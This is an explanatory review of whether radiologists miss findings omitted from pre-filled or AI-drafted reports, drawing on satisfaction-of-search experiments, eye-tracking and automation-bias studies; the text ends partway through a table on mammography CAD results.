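# Satisfaction of Search and Missed Omissions in Pre-Filled Radiology Reports

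## Pre-filled radiology reports and the errors they carry

A radiology report describes what a radiologist, a doctor who specialises in medical images, found in an X-ray or a scan. Other doctors rely on it to treat the patient, often without looking at the images themselves. A radiologist can dictate the report into an empty field, but in many departments some text is already there when the case opens. It may be a template that describes a healthy patient, a form that software has partly filled in, or a complete report that an AI model generated from the images. In each case, the radiologist corrects this draft and signs it. The worry is that radiologists who edit a draft look at the images differently from those who start with an empty field, and that findings missing from the draft will also be missing from the signed report.

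### From the images to the signature

*Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, by Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, describes adding an AI model that drafts reports from plain X-rays at a 12-hospital academic health system. Radiologists there ordinarily looked at the images, read the clinical history, dictated their findings and signed the report. The model processed each examination as the images came in, which took a median of three seconds, and its draft appeared in the reporting software as a template that the radiologist could select. Radiologists who selected it checked the text, edited it and signed. They reported 11,980 examinations this way between November 2023 and April 2024. The median draft needed word edits equal to 31% of its length for chest X-rays and 63% for other body parts, but these percentages don't show how many edits corrected a diagnosis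 and how many only changed the wording.

Radiologists often interpret the images and build the report in parallel, as Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) note in *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*. One radiologist may read the whole draft before looking at the scan, another may look at the scan first, and a third may go back and forth line by line. The workflow that Huang and colleagues describe does not impose an order.

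### Templates, forms and AI drafts

The simplest pre-filled report is the normal template, which describes every organ as normal. Dictation software can load one automatically. Hawkins, Hall and colleagues (2012), in *Prepopulated Radiology Report Templates*, describe systems that choose the standard report from the examination's procedure code, so that a chest CT (a scan that builds cross-sectional images from X-rays) opens with chest CT text. The systematic review *Structured reporting in radiology* describes some templates that mix prose with pick lists and fill-in fields. With either kind, the radiologist replaces whatever is not true of the patient with the actual findings. Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026), in *CRIMSON*, assume this practice in their scoring method for AI-generated reports. A score of zero means that a report is no more informative than a normal template, and a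 negative score means that a radiologist would probably find it harder to correct than the template.

A structured form replaces sentences with fields. *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues, 2025) tested a form at University Hospital Aachen in which the radiologist grades eight items on a chest X-ray, including heart size and the fluid around each lung. Every field starts at "none" or "normal", so the empty form is a normal template in another layout. Software can also fill the fields. The Aachen study used a neural network's predictions, and *A novel reporting workflow for automated integration of artificial intelligence results* (Jorg, Halfmann and colleagues, 2024) used a commercial detection tool at Mainz. In the Mainz form, the radiologist can click to add an AI finding to the final report or to reject it. If the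 tool missed a finding, there is nothing to click on, and the radiologist has to notice it in the image and enter it.

A free-text AI draft is a whole report written in prose. Huang and colleagues liken the radiologist's part to that of a senior doctor who "verifies and edits a trainee report". Hospitals have long worked from trainees' drafts, and according to *RadCLARE*, residents (doctors in specialist training) in most departments write preliminary reports that certified radiologists then review. *Revealing the most common reporting errors through data mining* (Vosshenrich, Nesic and colleagues, 2020) compared versions of 78,625 reports in Basel and found that reviewers changed an average of 4.1 words per report, and 6.4 per CT report. These figures don't count findings that both the resident and the reviewer missed, because those findings led to no edits.

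### Omission and fabrication

An omission is a finding that is visible in the images but missing from the draft, and a fabrication is a finding in the draft that the images do not show. Drafts also get details of real findings wrong, such as the side or the size, and Baharoon and colleagues sort these errors into eight kinds. The argument about drafts, however, is mostly about missing or invented findings.

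Suppose a chest CT shows a pleural effusion (fluid around a lung) and a 9 mm lung nodule. The pre-filled report correctly lists the effusion, but it also lists a rib fracture that isn't there and omits the nodule. Its lung section reads "No consolidation or mass" (consolidation is lung tissue that has filled with fluid or other material), a line from the normal template that Acosta and colleagues gave their readers. The radiologist should keep the effusion, delete the fracture and add the nodule. Omitting the nodule is probably the error that matters most to the patient, since the nodule may be an early cancer, and Baharoon and colleagues class nodules among the findings that change how doctors manage a patient.

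The missing nodule would have been a silent omission if the draft had contained no line about the lungs, and a false normal statement if the draft had read "No nodule". Templates produce the second kind much more often, because a normal template has a line for nearly every organ, and when the radiologist overlooks an abnormality, the normal statement stays in the report. AI models generate such lines too. The sample knee report that Huang and colleagues print includes "No fracture or dislocation is identified", and *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) notes that CT models can collapse into template-like reports that are nearly identical from one patient to the next. Silent omissions are more typical of closed forms, such as the Aachen form, which has no field for a broken rib.

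It is not obvious whether a wrong line in a draft report is more dangerous than a missing one. A line about the lungs gives a radiologist who checks the draft line by line a reason to look at them, but it may also reassure the radiologist enough that they don't look.

People who grade AI reports have not agreed on whether to count wrongly ruling out a finding differently from omitting it. Corbière and colleagues treat "no pulmonary edema" in a patient who has edema as an inversion of the finding's status, a separate error from never mentioning the finding. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) puts a wrong "no pneumothorax" (a pneumothorax is air trapped around the lung) in its own category, "Negation". Baharoon and colleagues discard all normal statements before they compare reports, so a draft that wrongly rules out a pneumothorax loses the same number of points as one that never mentions it.

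In the chest CT example, "no consolidation or mass" is literally true of a patient with a 9 mm nodule, because radiologists conventionally reserve "mass" for a lesion wider than 3 cm. Corbière and colleagues apply the rule that a negative statement rules out only the finding it names ("no bowel obstruction" does not rule out colitis), and under that rule the nodule is a silent omission. But the doctor who ordered the scan will read the line as meaning the lung is clear, so for that doctor it works as a false normal statement. Classifying it as a false normal statement seems better here, because the line sits where the report should mention the nodule. The error is also hard for the radiologist to catch, because comparing the line with the images word for word turns up nothing to correct.

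Errors of both sorts are common in current AI drafts. In a 2025 evaluation by the Mass General Brigham AI Arena and the American College of Radiology, reviewers judged drafts from an earlier Harrison.ai model clinically acceptable in 65.4% of evaluations, compared with 79.6% for radiologists' reports. These figures come from the company's *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), which describes the model's successor. Corbière and colleagues compared 13 CT models with a normal template that ignores the images, and most of the models left more clinically significant errors than the template did. The models' unsupported findings outnumbered their correct ones. Several chest X-ray models, however, did better than the template.

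Corbière and colleagues compare each draft with a radiologist's report, not with the images, and treat any abnormality missing from that report as absent. If the model reports a real finding that the radiologist missed, they would therefore count it as a fabrication.

### Two meanings of "omission error"

Before AI was used to draft radiology reports, automation researchers used "omission" and "commission" to describe human errors. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA, defines an omission error as a failure to notice a problem because an automated aid did not detect it. A commission error is following the aid's directive without checking it, or in spite of evidence against it. Both are signs of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output in place of one's own check. Radiology's professional societies adopted this usage. Geis, Brady and colleagues (2019) write in *Ethics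 of artificial intelligence in radiology* that omission errors occur when people fail to notice, or disregard, the failure of an AI tool. The usage continues in nursing, where the 2026 article *Deciding with the machine* describes omission as a failure to act when the system gives no signal.

Researchers who grade reports also use "omission" to describe the text itself. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026), which tests language models as graders, equates "omission of finding" with a false negative in the report. This kind of omission is already in the draft before any radiologist reads it. "Hallucination" is ambiguous too, since the review *Agentic AI and Large Language Models in Radiology* uses it for findings left out as well as findings made up.

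The terms "omission" and "commission" can be quite confusing when applied to both reports and readers. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017), medical students prescribed drugs with software that sometimes gave false warnings. A student who left out a safe drug because of a false warning had made a commission error. In the chest CT example, if the radiologist signs the report without the nodule, the text contains an omission. But a radiologist who relied on the draft's misleading "no consolidation or mass" made an error closer to what Skitka calls commission, though one might also call it an omission error because nothing flagged the nodule. It is simplest to keep "omission" and "fabrication" for the text and to use ordinary verbs for people, such as the reader "missed" the nodule or "accepted" the fracture.

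### Two claims that can come apart

Critics of drafts make two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that when a draft already lists an effusion, for example, the radiologist stops looking too soon and misses a nodule. This claim extends to drafts an effect called satisfaction of search, in which one abnormality lowers the chance of detecting another in the same image. The second is that the catch rate, the share of a draft's errors of one kind that the radiologist corrects before signing, is lower for omissions than for fabrications.

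Some made-up numbers show why neither claim implies the other. Suppose there are 100 patients like the one above, and radiologists who read the scans without a draft find the nodule in 60 of them. Radiologists with the draft also find it in 60, and they delete the false fracture in 90. Omissions survive four times as often as fabrications, but the draft has not affected the search, because small nodules are hard to see with or without it. If radiologists with the draft instead find only 40 nodules and delete only 40 fractures, the draft has made them miss 20 more nodules, even though the two catch rates are identical. Testing the search claim therefore requires a group that reads without a draft, while testing the catch-rate claim requires drafts that contain both kinds of error.

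Experiments outside radiology differ on whether people err more often when an automated aid misses something or when it gives wrong advice. Skitka had students monitor gauges and a map in a simplified flight simulation. Some had an automated aid that prompted them about events but missed six out of 100. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, and students without it missed 0.18, so the aid clearly made people less watchful. But when the aid gave a wrong directive, students followed it 3.92 times out of six, so wrong advice led to more errors than missing prompts did. The prescribing study found the opposite. Students missed the genuine prescribing error in 77.8% of scenarios where the software failed to warn them, against 49.1% with no warning software, and they followed a false warning in 64.3%. Neither task is much like reading a CT scan (the flight students had instruments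 that they knew to be accurate), so the numbers should not carry over to radiologists. The results do show that the more common error depends on the task.

Less searching does not necessarily lead to more missed findings either. In the Aachen experiment, eight readers (six residents and two medical students) reported chest X-rays in free text, on the empty form and on the form with AI suggestions. Average time per image fell from 88 seconds to 37 and then to 25. The number of rapid eye movements across the X-ray fell from 205 to 123 to 97, with most of the drop occurring before any AI was involved. Agreement with an expert panel, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), rose from 0.58 to 0.60 to 0.71, and the overall gain in accuracy came mainly from readers reporting abnormalities they had previously missed. The network alone scored 0.81, higher than the readers in any condition,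 so its suggestions were mostly worth accepting. These scores cover only the eight items on the form, so they cannot show whether readers would have noticed a finding that the form had no field for.

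## The view that a listed finding cuts the search short

Radiologists described satisfaction of search in the 1960s, before pre-filled reports, and psychologists have since reproduced it with people who have never read an X-ray. Supporters of this view reason that if finding an effusion makes a radiologist less likely to find a nodule, then opening a report that already lists the effusion should do the same from the start of the search. The effect appears in most experiments, but researchers disagree about its cause, and each explanation implies something different about which omissions in a draft a radiologist would miss.

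### From an explanation to an experiment

Tuddenham in 1962 and Smith in 1967 proposed the explanation that gave satisfaction of search its name, but nobody tested it for almost thirty years. According to *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021), both thought that a radiologist who finds one abnormality becomes satisfied with the meaning of the image and stops searching too soon. If the task is to separate abnormal images from normal ones, one abnormality is enough to classify the image.

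Radiologists might miss more nodules in patients who have an effusion than in patients who don't, but this wouldn't show that finding the effusion cut the search short. The X-rays of the two groups differ in many other ways, and the fluid may simply hide some of the nodules. *Satisfaction of Search in Diagnostic Radiology* (Berbaum, Franken and colleagues, 1990) avoided this problem by using two copies of the same image. One showed only the patient's real abnormality, called the native lesion. The other also had a simulated lung nodule that didn't overlap the native lesion. The study scored only what readers reported about the native lesion. Since that lesion looked the same in both copies, a drop in its detection had to come from the added nodule.

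They measured detection with receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curves. An ROC curve plots how often a reader correctly reports an abnormality against how often they report one that isn't there, at each level of confidence. The area under the curve measures how well readers tell abnormal images from normal ones, regardless of how readily they report abnormalities. The average area fell when the nodule was present (p = 0.025). The evidence was weaker when the researchers pooled all readers into one curve (p = 0.080 for the area and 0.047 for a related measure).

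This matched-image design became the standard in radiology, and researchers have since found the effect in X-rays of the abdomen and skeleton and in scans of patients with several injuries. Its limitation is that it shows what happens when a nodule is present, while all the explanations are about what happens after a reader has found the nodule.

### Did readers stop early?

In *Time Course of Satisfaction of Search*, Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1991) timed ten readers and found that they spent the same total time on images with one lesion, two lesions or none. If satisfied readers stopped searching, they should have closed a case sooner when it contained an extra, easily found abnormality. In a typical reading of 46 seconds, they found the simulated nodule at 18 seconds and the native lesion at 25. The nodule made them less accurate on the native lesions even though it did not shorten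 their search.

Many researchers took this as a refutation. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, writes that Berbaum's work showed the idea that readers stop searching early to be "not, in fact, correct", but he concedes that giving up too quickly does seem to contribute to some of these errors.

Equal total times are weaker evidence than they look, because the total includes the time a reader spends examining and reporting the nodule. Suppose a radiologist spends 46 seconds searching an image without a nodule and 46 seconds on a copy with one, including 10 seconds on the nodule itself. That leaves 36 seconds to search for anything else, 10 fewer than on the first image.

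A similar effect appeared in chest CT. Berbaum, Schartz and colleagues (2012), in *Satisfaction of Search from Detection of Pulmonary Nodules in Computed Tomography*, gave readers 70 examinations, half of them with subtle abnormalities, and again added nodules. According to *Satisfaction of search* (Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues, 2026), those readers spent 9 seconds longer on the slices containing the nodule and 12 seconds less on the other slices, with no significant difference in total time. Most of the readers were residents and fellows, so more experienced radiologists might behave differently. Still, this is the best evidence from real medical images that finding one thing shortens the search for others, and it comes from the type of scan where an omitted nodule is easiest to overlook.

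A third timing study is hard to use as evidence because of its time limit. Radiologists had 30 seconds for each chest X-ray and spent less time on images with two abnormalities than on images with one, but according to the 2021 review by Adamo and colleagues, they ran out of time on more than 80% of trials.

### Where the eyes went

Eye tracking tests this view more directly. Wolfe describes the three classes into which eye-tracking researchers sort missed abnormalities. In a search error, the radiologist's eyes never land on the abnormality. In a recognition error, they land on it for less than about half a second. In a decision error, the radiologist looks at it for a long time but doesn't report it. A radiologist who stops searching too soon should mostly make search errors.

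Radiologists reading chest X-rays mostly did not cut their search short after finding an abnormality. Samuel (1995), in *Mechanism of Satisfaction of Search*, tracked the gaze of eight radiologists as they read images with simulated nodules, native abnormalities or both. They had looked at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed. They looked for a long time even at nodules they missed when the image was otherwise normal, but not when it also had a native abnormality. Native abnormalities made nodules harder to find, but nodules did not make native abnormalities harder to find, which is the opposite of the result in Berbaum's first experiment. Samuel concluded that obvious abnormalities capture attention at the expense of subtle ones, whether the subtle ones are nodules or native abnormalities.

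Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1998), in *Role of faulty visual search in the satisfaction of search effect*, found even less sign of a shortened search. Their 20 radiologists spent 7.80 seconds looking at the native abnormalities they missed when a nodule was present and 7.45 seconds when it wasn't. The study used only ten radiographs, but it found no reduction in viewing time that early stopping could explain.

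A reader who looks at an abnormality but misses it has either failed to recognise it or recognised something and dismissed it. To distinguish between these errors, Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (2000), in *Role of faulty decision making in the satisfaction of search effect*, asked 20 readers to say aloud which features they were considering. Most of the misses were failures of recognition. Talking aloud also nearly removed the satisfaction of search effect, perhaps because people search more systematically when they describe what they are doing.

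Abdominal X-rays gave the opposite result. Radiologists report fewer abnormalities outside the gut when the patient has been given a contrast material that makes the gut stand out brightly. Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1996), in *Cause of satisfaction of search effects in contrast studies of the abdomen*, tracked ten radiologists and found that they spent significantly less time on the regions without contrast than on the same regions of a plain X-ray. Their misses in the contrast images were mainly failures to scan. The researchers had picked the patients whose images produced the largest drops in reported abnormalities in an earlier experiment, so the size of the effect is probably not typical, but the type of error is still informative.

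CT seems to be closer to the abdominal case. In *Searching in Three Dimensions*, Drew, Vo and colleagues (2011) tracked radiologists reading chest CTs and found that they often missed a lesion because they had never looked at it. Wolfe, one of the researchers, calls some of them "drillers", who keep their eyes on one small region and scroll through the whole stack before moving to another region, and others "scanners", who look over a whole slice before moving slowly to the next. He suggests that both groups may overestimate how much of the scan they have covered.

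Early stopping probably matters more when there is more to search. In 46 seconds, a radiologist can look at most of a single chest X-ray, so most misses there are failures to recognise something already seen. A CT can have hundreds of slices, so a radiologist who stops early leaves parts of it unseen. However, the eye-tracking studies of CT did not compare scans with and without an extra abnormality, so they show that radiologists leave lesions unseen but not that an earlier finding is the reason.

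*Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015* (Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues, 2015) repeated the original design with 20 radiologists and 64 digital chest X-rays. Adding a nodule made no difference to how accurately the radiologists detected other abnormalities (p = 0.93) or to how long they looked (p = 0.58), but it did make them more reluctant to report those abnormalities. When the researchers reanalysed the older studies with modern methods, they found the same reluctance, along with a real loss of accuracy. They don't know why the loss of accuracy disappeared in the newer experiment. Whether readers lose accuracy or become more reluctant makes no difference to a patient whose abnormality goes unreported, but it matters for the theory, because a more cautious reader should also report fewer findings that aren't there.

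### Three other explanations

Because the evidence for early stopping was mixed, researchers proposed other causes of missed findings. The perceptual-set explanation is that finding one abnormality primes the reader to look for more of the same kind. A radiologist who has just found a nodule would be more prepared to see another nodule than a broken rib.

The best evidence comes from a simulated baggage-screening task with close to 100 possible targets, described in the 2021 review by Adamo and colleagues. People missed fewer second targets when the two items shared a colour or a category, such as a gun and bullets, and fewest when the two were identical. They still missed some identical targets, so similarity can't fully explain the misses. In another experiment, the effect appeared even when both targets were equally faint.

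A second explanation, the depletion account, is that the found abnormality uses up attention and memory that the reader needs for the rest of the image. In one experiment that supports it, people searched for Ts among Ls. They missed fewer of the remaining Ts when the T they had found disappeared from the screen than when it stayed visible. People also missed more second targets when other items crowded around those targets, although crowding did not harm the detection of a single target. And they often missed a second target if their eyes reached it within about 200 to 500 milliseconds of the first, a lapse that psychologists call the attentional blink. The blink could also explain some of the evidence for early stopping, since a person who glances at the second target during the blink and then quits has no later chance to notice it. However, the depletion account doesn't explain why a found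 target should go on using up resources.

Adamo and colleagues proposed the attentional template theory to fill that gap. In their theory, the first target a person finds becomes the template, the mental picture of what they are looking for. The person holds it in visual working memory, the small short-term store for what one has just seen. This leaves less capacity for noticing anything else and steers attention toward similar items. The template fades with time, so people who keep searching should recover. The theory fits all the earlier findings well, partly because Adamo and colleagues designed it to, and they called it "largely untested".

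Two years later, Adamo, Roque and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Assessing satisfaction of search in virtual mammograms for experienced and novice searchers*. They showed simulated breast X-rays containing up to two lesions, either masses or calcifications (small calcium deposits), to 34 people with experience of reading breast images and 42 undergraduates. On average, the searchers found 52.2% of lesions that appeared alone, but 29.6% of the same lesions when they had already found another one in the image.

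The undergraduates behaved as the theory predicts. They found 36.7% of second lesions that resembled the first and 18.9% of those that didn't. The experienced group found 29.4% and 29.8%, so similarity made no difference to whether they found the second lesion, though they found it faster when it resembled the first (3.9 seconds against 5.7). Experience may have taught them to keep looking for different kinds of lesion. But they did no better overall than the undergraduates, and clicked on at least one spot without a lesion in more than half of the trials, so they may not have been able to use much of their knowledge on these images. They also could not zoom or adjust the contrast.

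### Faces hidden in forests

By 2021, early stopping had become the least favoured explanation. Hollingworth and colleagues then designed a fairer test of it, with crowded images, targets that blend into the background and a time limit. They hid semi-transparent faces in photographs of forests and jungles and asked people to find the "ghosts". They used an algorithm to compare each face with every region of the photograph, then placed some faces where the background closely resembled them, which made them hard to see, and others where it resembled them less. Each photograph had three versions, with an easy face, a hard face or both, and each participant saw only one of the three.

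When participants found a face, they clicked on it, rated their confidence, said whether the face was happy or angry, and went back to searching. They clicked an "X" when they thought they were done. The 60 lay participants had 30 minutes for 60 scenes. The 18 radiologists, recruited at the 2023 European Congress of Radiology in Vienna, had 15 minutes for 30 scenes.

| | 60 lay people | 18 radiologists |
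|---|---|---|
| Found the easy face when it was alone | 95.0% | 96.3% |
| Found the easy face beside a hard one | 95.0% | 94.4% |
| Found the hard face when it was alone | 58.3% | 68.5% |
| Found the hard face beside an easy one | 48.1% | 50.0% |
| Time until they quit, easy face found and hard face missed | 12.8 s | 21.2 s |
| Time until they quit, lone hard face missed | 16.5 s | 31.9 s |

The easy face lowered detection of the hard face by about 10 percentage points among lay participants and about 18 among radiologists. The hard face did not measurably reduce detection of the easy one, which matches Samuel's finding in chest X-rays.

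The two rows of times are the direct test of early stopping. Having learned from the older studies, the researchers subtracted the time lay participants spent clicking and rating, so that only searching counted. People who had found an easy face stopped searching almost four seconds sooner than people who had found nothing, even though each scene still contained a hard face that they had missed. For the radiologists, a programming error kept the software from recording how long the ratings took, so their 21.2 seconds includes time spent reporting the easy face. Since that reporting took the lay participants about 3.8 seconds, the real difference in the radiologists' search times was probably larger than the table shows.

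The researchers then asked whether people who stopped sooner also missed more. In scenes that contained only an easy face, they measured how long each lay participant kept searching after reporting it. This varied from 2.4 to 21.2 seconds. People who searched longer found more of the hard faces in scenes that had both kinds (a correlation of 0.54), and the presence of an easy face reduced their detection of hard faces by less (−0.32). The second correlation matters more, because a patient person will find more hard faces in any scene. It is modest, and differences in persistence account for about a tenth of the differences between people in the size of that reduction.

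Hollingworth and colleagues conclude that early stopping is a substantial cause of the effect, and they make a good case for this task, but there are several reasons to be careful about applying their conclusion to a reading room. The radiologists were looking for faces, and their training doesn't tell them where in a forest a face is likely to be. Only 18 took part, although the researchers had calculated that they needed 40. Each saw six scenes with only the hard-to-find face and six with both faces, so the radiologists found the hard face in 74 of 108 viewings (68.5%) when it was alone and 54 of 108 (50.0%) when it wasn't. They also averaged 26.9 of the 30 seconds allowed per scene, so the time limit may have pushed them to stop. Time pressure is a less likely explanation for the lay participants, who averaged only 18.6 seconds.

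The mix of scenes in the experiment also gave people a reason to stop early. Each lay participant saw 60 scenes. Of the 36 with an easy face, 12 also had a hard one, and of the 24 without an easy face, 12 had a hard one. A hard face was therefore present in one third of the scenes with an easy face and half of the scenes without one. A participant who noticed this would be right to give up sooner after finding an easy face. The radiologists' scenes had the same proportions.

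A patient with one fracture or one metastasis is often more likely than other patients to have a second. People seem to respond to such odds. Adamo and colleagues' 2021 review describes an experiment in which searchers who expected a second target searched for longer. Wolfe compares the problem to berry picking, where a picker gathers more by leaving a bush once it yields less than the average bush in the field. A radiologist with a long queue might follow the same rule without noticing, although the average yield of the other cases is irrelevant to a patient with an unreported cancer.

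### Why a simple comparison exaggerates the effect

The 58.3% figure covers all the scenes with a lone hard face, and the 48.1% figure covers all the scenes with both faces, whether or not people found the easy face first. To study the effect of finding the easy face, researchers usually keep only the scenes where people found it first or found nothing else. In these scenes, the lay participants found the hard face 46.2% of the time.

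Comparing that 46.2% with 58.3% would be unfair, however. Sometimes a person happens to spot the hard face first, perhaps because it lies near where they started looking. Keeping only the scenes where the easy face was found first excludes these lucky finds, while the scenes with a lone hard face still include theirs. The easy face would therefore seem to make the hard one harder to find even if the two had no influence on each other.

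Becker, Anderson and Brascamp proposed a correction in 2020, which calculates what the figure should be if the easy face did no harm. Let *p* be the rate at which people find the hard face when it is alone, and let *q* be the share of double finds in which the easy face came first. The expected rate is then

*p* × *q* / (*p* × *q* + 1 − *p*).

For the lay participants, *p* is 0.583. They found both faces in 46.7% of the scenes that had both, finding the easy face first in 41.1% and the hard face first in 5.6%. So *q* is 41.1 / 46.7, or 0.88.

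Suppose a person searches 100 scenes that contain both faces and finds the easy one in all of them. If the easy face doesn't make the hard one harder to find, the person also finds the hard face in 58.3 scenes. In 12% of those, or about 7 scenes, the person finds the hard face first, and the researchers drop these scenes. That leaves 51.3 finds in 93 scenes, or 55.2%. Hollingworth and colleagues report 55.4%, probably because they calculated the figure for each participant and then averaged.

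So the fair comparison is 46.2% against about 55%, a gap of 9 points. The uncorrected gap is 12 points, so a quarter of the apparent effect came from how the researchers selected the scenes. The effect remained statistically significant after the correction (p = 0.003). For the radiologists, the expected rate was 66.3% and the observed rate 47.4%.

The result depends on which version of the correction one uses. In the version that Adamo and colleagues set out in their review, *p* is the rate at which people find the hard target in images that have both. For the lay participants that is 48.1%, which gives an expected rate of about 45%, slightly below what they achieved, so the effect disappears. This seems to be the wrong version for the forest scenes, though. People found the easy face in 95% of the scenes that had both, so the 48.1% already includes any harm it did, and using that rate as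 the baseline hides the harm. The rate for the hard face alone is a better baseline when the scenes are otherwise identical.

The mammogram experiment also compared how often readers found a second lesion with how often they found the same lesion alone in matched images with the same surroundings. Matching makes the comparison much fairer, but Becker and colleagues argue that it doesn't remove all the bias. Some of the drop from 52.2% to 29.6% may therefore come from the selection of trials.

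### What the view predicts for drafts

In all these experiments, readers found the first abnormality themselves, whereas a draft report lists it for them. If reading a listed finding affects the radiologist's search in the same way as discovering one, the evidence supports some fairly specific predictions.

The best-supported prediction of this view is that obvious findings in a draft should do more harm than subtle ones, and that the harm should fall on subtle omissions. Samuel's radiologists and Hollingworth's participants both missed hard targets after finding easy ones, but not the reverse. An AI model that reliably reports large effusions but often leaves out small nodules would therefore produce the most harmful combination.

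The view also predicts that radiologists will leave more omissions uncorrected when the draft lists more findings. This is more of an extrapolation, since the experiments compared one target with two and did not test longer lists. Each explanation gives some reason to expect it. A long list makes a case feel complete, and it gives the radiologist more to check and remember before looking for anything new. A normal template lists no findings, so on this view it should not shorten the search, though it may do other harm.

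An invented finding could cut the search short as much as a real one if the radiologist believes it. Hollingworth and colleagues point out that the effect is especially serious when the first finding is a false alarm and the missed one is a cancer. In the chest CT example, a radiologist who accepts the nonexistent rib fracture has one more reason to feel that the scan has been explained. If the radiologist checks the rib and deletes the fracture, it no longer adds to that feeling, but checking it has still taken time and attention.

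Each explanation predicts that different omissions from the draft will remain in the signed report. If radiologists stop searching early, the remaining omissions should be in parts of the scan they hadn't reached. If the draft's findings act as a template, a radiologist whose draft lists a nodule should still notice a second nodule fairly easily but could overlook a fracture. If radiologists become more reluctant to report things, doubtful findings should go unreported wherever they are, and the signed reports should also contain fewer false alarms.

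Total reading time is a poor test of this view, because a draft saves dictation time and the CT readers shifted their time between slices without reading any faster overall. A better measure would be how long radiologists look at the parts of the scan that the draft doesn't mention. Another test would be to delete the lines about the effusion and the fracture from the chest CT draft in the earlier example, but keep "No consolidation or mass". If the view is right, radiologists given the shorter draft should find the nodule more often.

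## The view that readers trust the draft and check only what it says

On this view, a radiologist can miss a nodule that the draft omits without having found anything else first, because radiologists expect the draft to be mostly right. They take the absence of a finding from the draft as evidence that the patient doesn't have it. They also check the draft sentence by sentence, so they check any finding it fabricates but none that it fails to mention. The effusion in the chest CT example plays no part in this explanation, and a draft that listed no findings could mislead the radiologist just as badly.

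Trusting a draft and checking it line by line are separate habits. The text of a normal template is the same for every patient, so a radiologist has no reason to treat it as evidence about this one. But a radiologist who works down the template correcting whatever is wrong could still miss a finding that no line mentions. An AI draft also encourages line-by-line checking, but it encourages trust as well, because a model has processed the images and is often right. If trust causes most of the missed findings, radiologists should miss more with an AI draft than with a template containing the same words. They should miss about as many with either if the main cause is line-by-line checking.

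### What it costs to check a line

Suppose the invented fracture in the example is in the left seventh rib. The radiologist follows that rib through the scan, sees that it is intact and deletes the line. To find the omitted nodule, the radiologist has to search both lungs. If the scan has 300 slices, each 1 mm thick, a 9 mm nodule appears on about nine of them. Its volume is about 0.4 millilitres, less than a ten-thousandth of the lungs' roughly five litres.

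| Text in the draft | What a line-by-line check involves | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| "Fracture of the left seventh rib" (invented) | Following one rib | The radiologist deletes it |
| "No nodule" (wrong) | Searching both lungs | The radiologist corrects it only after a thorough search |
| "No consolidation or mass" (literally true) | Looking over the lungs for something large | The line stays and the nodule may go unreported |
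| No line about the lungs | Nothing | The nodule goes unreported |

A radiologist can check the draft's line about the fracture by looking at one place, but can confirm "no nodule" only by searching both lungs in full. Most "no nodule" lines are true, so most of these searches only confirm the draft. The radiologist may therefore be tempted to glance at the lungs and move on, and a false line then stays in the report even though the radiologist could have checked it.

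This difference in effort depends on how much of the scan a line covers, and only indirectly on whether the error is an omission or a fabrication. Refuting an invented "scattered tiny nodules", with no location, requires a search of both lungs, while a wrong "heart size is normal" can be caught with one look at the heart. Omissions probably take more effort to catch on average, since a draft that lists a finding usually gives its location. But an experiment that compared invented rib fractures with missing lung nodules would partly measure the difference between checking ribs and checking lungs.

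The view also fits some radiologists better than others. Acosta and colleagues describe other habits besides line-by-line reading, and a radiologist who goes through the whole scan before opening the draft has already searched the lungs.

### Students and pilots

The idea that people stop checking when a machine checks for them comes largely from aviation. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues looked for automation bias in professional pilots. The flight-simulation experiment that Skitka described to NASA and published with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999 tested whether the automation itself was the cause.

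All 80 students used a joystick to stay aligned with a moving target while they watched the gauges and the map, and half of them had the automated aid. According to Aviation Today's *Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), students with the aid followed about 65% of its false directives and missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without it.

The 41% figure is expected if people take the absence of an alert as an all-clear. The 65% figure doesn't fit well with the idea that people check whatever a machine tells them, since one glance at a gauge would have exposed the error and most students didn't look or didn't act on what they saw. But the students were also steering the whole time. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), complacency appears when a manual task competes with the automated one for attention, and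 it affects experts as well as beginners. A radiologist with a draft has no competing task like steering and can take longer over a doubtful line.

The students did not trust the aid blindly. When Skitka asked them how often it had announced events correctly, they guessed about 81% on average, below the true figure of 94%. Those who said that it let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

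Pilots were fooled as easily. Aviation Today describes a simulated flight in which the cockpit display showed a false engine fire message. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators of a fire were available, but nearly all the pilots shut the engine down. On a questionnaire afterwards, they wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

A follow-up experiment with 144 students better supports the argument about the effort of checking. Some worked alone and some in pairs, and some saw the word "Verify" beside every directive. Neither the partner nor the label made a difference. Students whom Skitka warned about both kinds of error followed an average of 2.59 false directives out of six, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but the warning did not reduce the number of unannounced events they missed. A student who remembers the warning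 can check a directive against one gauge, whereas catching an unannounced event means watching all the gauges constantly. The "Verify" label could not help with unannounced events, because there was no directive to attach it to.

### Cancers without a mark

The closest early test in radiology used computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms (breast X-rays). A mammogram that shows a cancer but has no marks is a good stand-in for a draft report that omits a finding. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) used mammograms from 60 women, 30 of whom had cancer, and deliberately included many cancers that the software had missed. Nine of the 30 cancer cases had no marks, and 11 had marks only in the wrong places.

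Twenty film readers at British screening centres saw the mammograms with the software's output and decided which women to recall for further tests. They recalled only 52% of the women with cancer. The researchers then asked 19 other readers to judge the same films without CAD, to find out whether the cancers were hard to see.

| Correct decisions | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
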